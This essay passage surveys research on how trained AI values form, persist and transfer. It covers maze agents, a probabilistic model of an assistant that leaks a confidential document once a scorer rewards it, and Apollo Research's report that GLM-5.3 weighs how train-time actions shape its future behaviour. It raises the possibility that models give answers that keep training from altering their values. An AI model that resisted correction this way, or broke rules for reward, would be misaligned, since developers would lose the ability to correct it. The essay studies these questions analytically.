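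Political preferences can also pass from one model to another through training data that doesn't discuss politics. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite political leanings answer 5,000 questions from tests of arithmetic, general knowledge or common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models took on the leanings of the models that had written the answers. A human student would probably not pick up a teacher's politics from answers like these.

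### Goals that outlast their rewards

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied much simpler agents, which learned to find coloured shapes in small mazes. An agent might earn one point for reaching a red cross and lose 0.1 for every other step. This reward doesn't determine whether the agent learns to seek red things, crosses, or only red crosses.

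To tell these goals apart, Brown and Young put each of 108 trained agents into new mazes that contained two objects, and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. If an agent has consistent preferences, it should be possible to give every object a score such that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

With a gap of 1.5 between the scores, for example, the agent would choose A about 82% of the time. Brown and Young worked out the scores from three-quarters of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had a fairly coherent ranking of objects, including many they had never seen in training. Shape usually affected the ranking more than colour did.

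Most of the agents had a second stage of training, usually with a different object. Afterwards, they were still attracted to the features they had learned to seek in the first stage, even when the second stage no longer rewarded those features. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses might still go out of its way to reach a diamond. In the terms used earlier for people, the agents' values developed rather than being replaced.

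However, the training mazes in this comparison held only one object each. An agent learning to reach crosses never had to pass a diamond, so the second stage of training never discouraged its old goal. A youth worker who joined the police, by contrast, might find a reason on every patrol to stop being patient with teenagers.

The order of training also affected the agents' preferences. When both objects had the same shape, the agents sought that shape more strongly and learned less about the second object's colour. An agent that learned red crosses before black ones could therefore end up with different preferences from one that learned black crosses first.

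### Why long experience is harder to undo

An old preference may not last when new experience counts against it. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, offer a mathematical model of how long it survives. For example, an AI assistant might often get requests for a confidential document. It can complete the task by sending the document or follow the rule by withholding it. At first it works among people, who reward it only for following the rule. Its developers then move it to a test environment, where an automatic scorer rewards it only for completing the task.

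The assistant keeps count of which action earned a reward. If it starts with no leaning either way, its chance of breaking the rule is

P(breaks the rule) = (1 + n) / (2 + h + n)

where h is the number of times people rewarded it for following the rule and n is the number of times the scorer rewarded breaking it. After 100 experiences with people, the chance is 1/102, or about 1%. Fifty experiences with the scorer raise it to 51/152, or 34%, and it takes 100 to reach a half. Had the assistant started with 1,000 experiences among people, those 100 with the scorer would have raised its chance of breaking the rule to only 9%. Each new experience counts for less when there are more old ones to average it with, just as one bad exam does little to the average of a student who has taken a hundred.

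Experience gives much less protection against a first violation:

| Experiences with people | Experiences with the scorer before it breaks the rule half the time | Before a first violation is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

The chance of a violation is small each time but keeps growing, and these small chances add up. With a hundred times as much experience, the first violation takes less than ten times as long to occur. If many copies of the assistant are running, the first violation among them is likely to come even sooner.

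All this protection depends on the assistant's memory. If the assistant forgets, and after each experience moves a tenth of the way towards whatever was just rewarded, the scorer could reverse its behaviour within seven experiences, however long it had spent among people.

Brennan and colleagues call the assistant's time among people socialisation, but it is unclear whether its values have changed. Its counts estimate how often each action earns a reward, and the rule that turns them into choices stays the same. On that reading, only a belief has changed, as it did for Malik during his police training. But Malik also wanted to keep teenagers safe, while the only thing we could call a wish in this assistant is the rule itself.

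In their model, selection can also closely resemble learning. Suppose two equally large families of agents have fixed behaviour, with one breaking the rule 80% of the time and the other 20%, for an average of 50%. If only the agents that followed the rule are copied, the stricter family grows to four-fifths of the population and the average falls to 32%, although neither family has changed. Brennan and colleagues prove that, with a suitable starting mix of families, this average moves exactly as the behaviour of a single learning agent would. Someone who measured only the population average therefore could not tell selection from learning.

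This theory is about agents that keep exact counts. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but they say these don't establish that language models in use work the same way.

### Treating a person's means as ends

An agent that learns from human choices can also misread them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables more, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. In the second case, her preference is derived from her wish to be healthy, and she would be delighted if the assistant found a healthy ice cream.

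Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods of learning from people's choices do not distinguish what people value for its own sake from what they value as a means to something else. These methods treat each choice as a response to its immediate reward, but people often choose something for what it leads to later. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent treats a situation's total long-run value as if it were an immediate reward, and so treats means as ends.

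Even a small confusion of this kind can ruin the result. In their example, with invented numbers, an agent waits an average of 98 steps for an opportunity. It spends one step preparing, for a reward of −1, and one step collecting a reward of 100, then goes back to waiting. A full round takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 a step. The agent could also keep preparing forever, which would earn −1 a step.

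Now suppose its reward mistakenly includes 5 points for each step spent preparing, on the grounds that preparation leads to good things. A full round then earns 105 points in 100 steps, or 1.05 a step, while endless preparation earns 5 a step. An agent that maximises this reward will prepare forever, which is the worst possible outcome by the correct measure, even though the mistaken bonus is only a twentieth of the prize.

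The mistake is so harmful because the prize is rare and there is no limit on how often the agent can prepare. If opportunities came after a single step of waiting, a full round would earn 35 points a step even with the mistaken bonus, and the agent would still pursue the prize.

Mill's miser also came to treat a means as an end, but the means was his own, and the change came after years of handling money. Here, the assistant treats Alice's means as an end, while she still eats vegetables only for her health. If new evidence showed that vegetables were bad for her, she would stop eating them, but the assistant might keep serving them.

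### Agents that can influence their own values

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave coding agents short statements of values based on Schwartz's theory. The agents all ran on Claude Opus 5, and each worked on a program over 15 sessions, reading its statement at the start of every session. The openness statement included an instruction to prefer bold changes, and the conservation statement included one to reuse proven approaches. On a contest problem about drawing a polygon, agents with the openness statement averaged 571,927 points, and those with the conservation statement averaged 511,544.

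In another version, the agents could rewrite their statements as they went along. The openness agents then did worse than before, with 557,242 points, and the conservation agents did better, with 536,851. Across all six groups, including two with no real values in their instructions, the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank to a third of its earlier size. Each group had only ten runs, all on one problem.

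The agents' scores moved closer together, but this does not show that they converged on the same values, because their statements mostly became longer and much more specific to the problem. By Schwartz's definition, guidance that applies only to drawing one polygon is not a value. The model's weights also never changed, so this was more like someone rewriting her notes than coming to care about something new.

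A model might influence its values more deeply through what it does during training, since training will strengthen some of its answers. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, report that the language model occasionally considered, without prompting, that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers' best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to score well in reinforcement learning.

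The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But an agent with bad goals would have the same reason to preserve them. A model that behaves well in training may therefore have the values its developers intended, or it may have other values and be giving answers that keep training from changing them. Højmark and Newman did not find that this model was hiding bad goals, but their examples make the second explanation harder to dismiss for other models.

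### Whether trained values can be a model's own

Anthropic trains its Claude models using a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version describes the character Anthropic hopes Claude will have, and addresses the worry that values from training can't really belong to the model. Anthropic answers that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It hopes Claude will examine these values and endorse them, so that its actions express a coherent character. This is close to Frankfurt's view that a desire can be someone's own because they endorse it, wherever it came from.

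Anthropic also accepts that training on the constitution shapes Claude's opinion of it, so it does not treat Claude's approval as strong evidence that the document is right. That seems correct, for the same reason that Beth's dean could not defend himself by pointing to her happiness. A value could be Claude's own in Frankfurt's sense and still be bad.

Claude's constitution says that it "is likely to change in important ways in the future", a line Forethought quotes in *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*. Forethought argues that the behaviour developers choose for present models will still have a large influence on later ones. Later models could, for example, inherit values the way Liu and colleagues' smaller models picked up their teachers' politics from arithmetic. If Anthropic asks a future Claude whether to revise the constitution, the answer may also depend on values that came from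 an earlier version of it.

### Where the comparison with people fails

A language model doesn't choose its training, so it resembles a conscript more than a volunteer. But an Argentine conscript arrived at the barracks with values formed over about twenty years, which the army had to work with or against. Before post-training, a language model has learned to continue the writing of very different kinds of people. It may have leanings, but it probably doesn't have a settled outlook like the one the dean took from Beth. If so, Mele's objection to overriding someone's values applies less to the first stage of post-training than to later stages, when the model has more values to override.

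People also have bodies and lives outside their roles. An officer needs sleep and money, and we can watch how she treats her children or what she does after she retires. A model has no such life outside its role. Researchers can ask it about new topics or put it in new mazes, but these tests are weaker substitutes because the model may treat them as part of the same job.

Reward also works differently for a model than for an officer, who wants a bonus and can spend it. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the weights, and a model need not want it or even represent it. Whether a change continues after rewards end is therefore a weaker test for a model, which keeps its trained behaviour simply because nobody is changing its weights any more.
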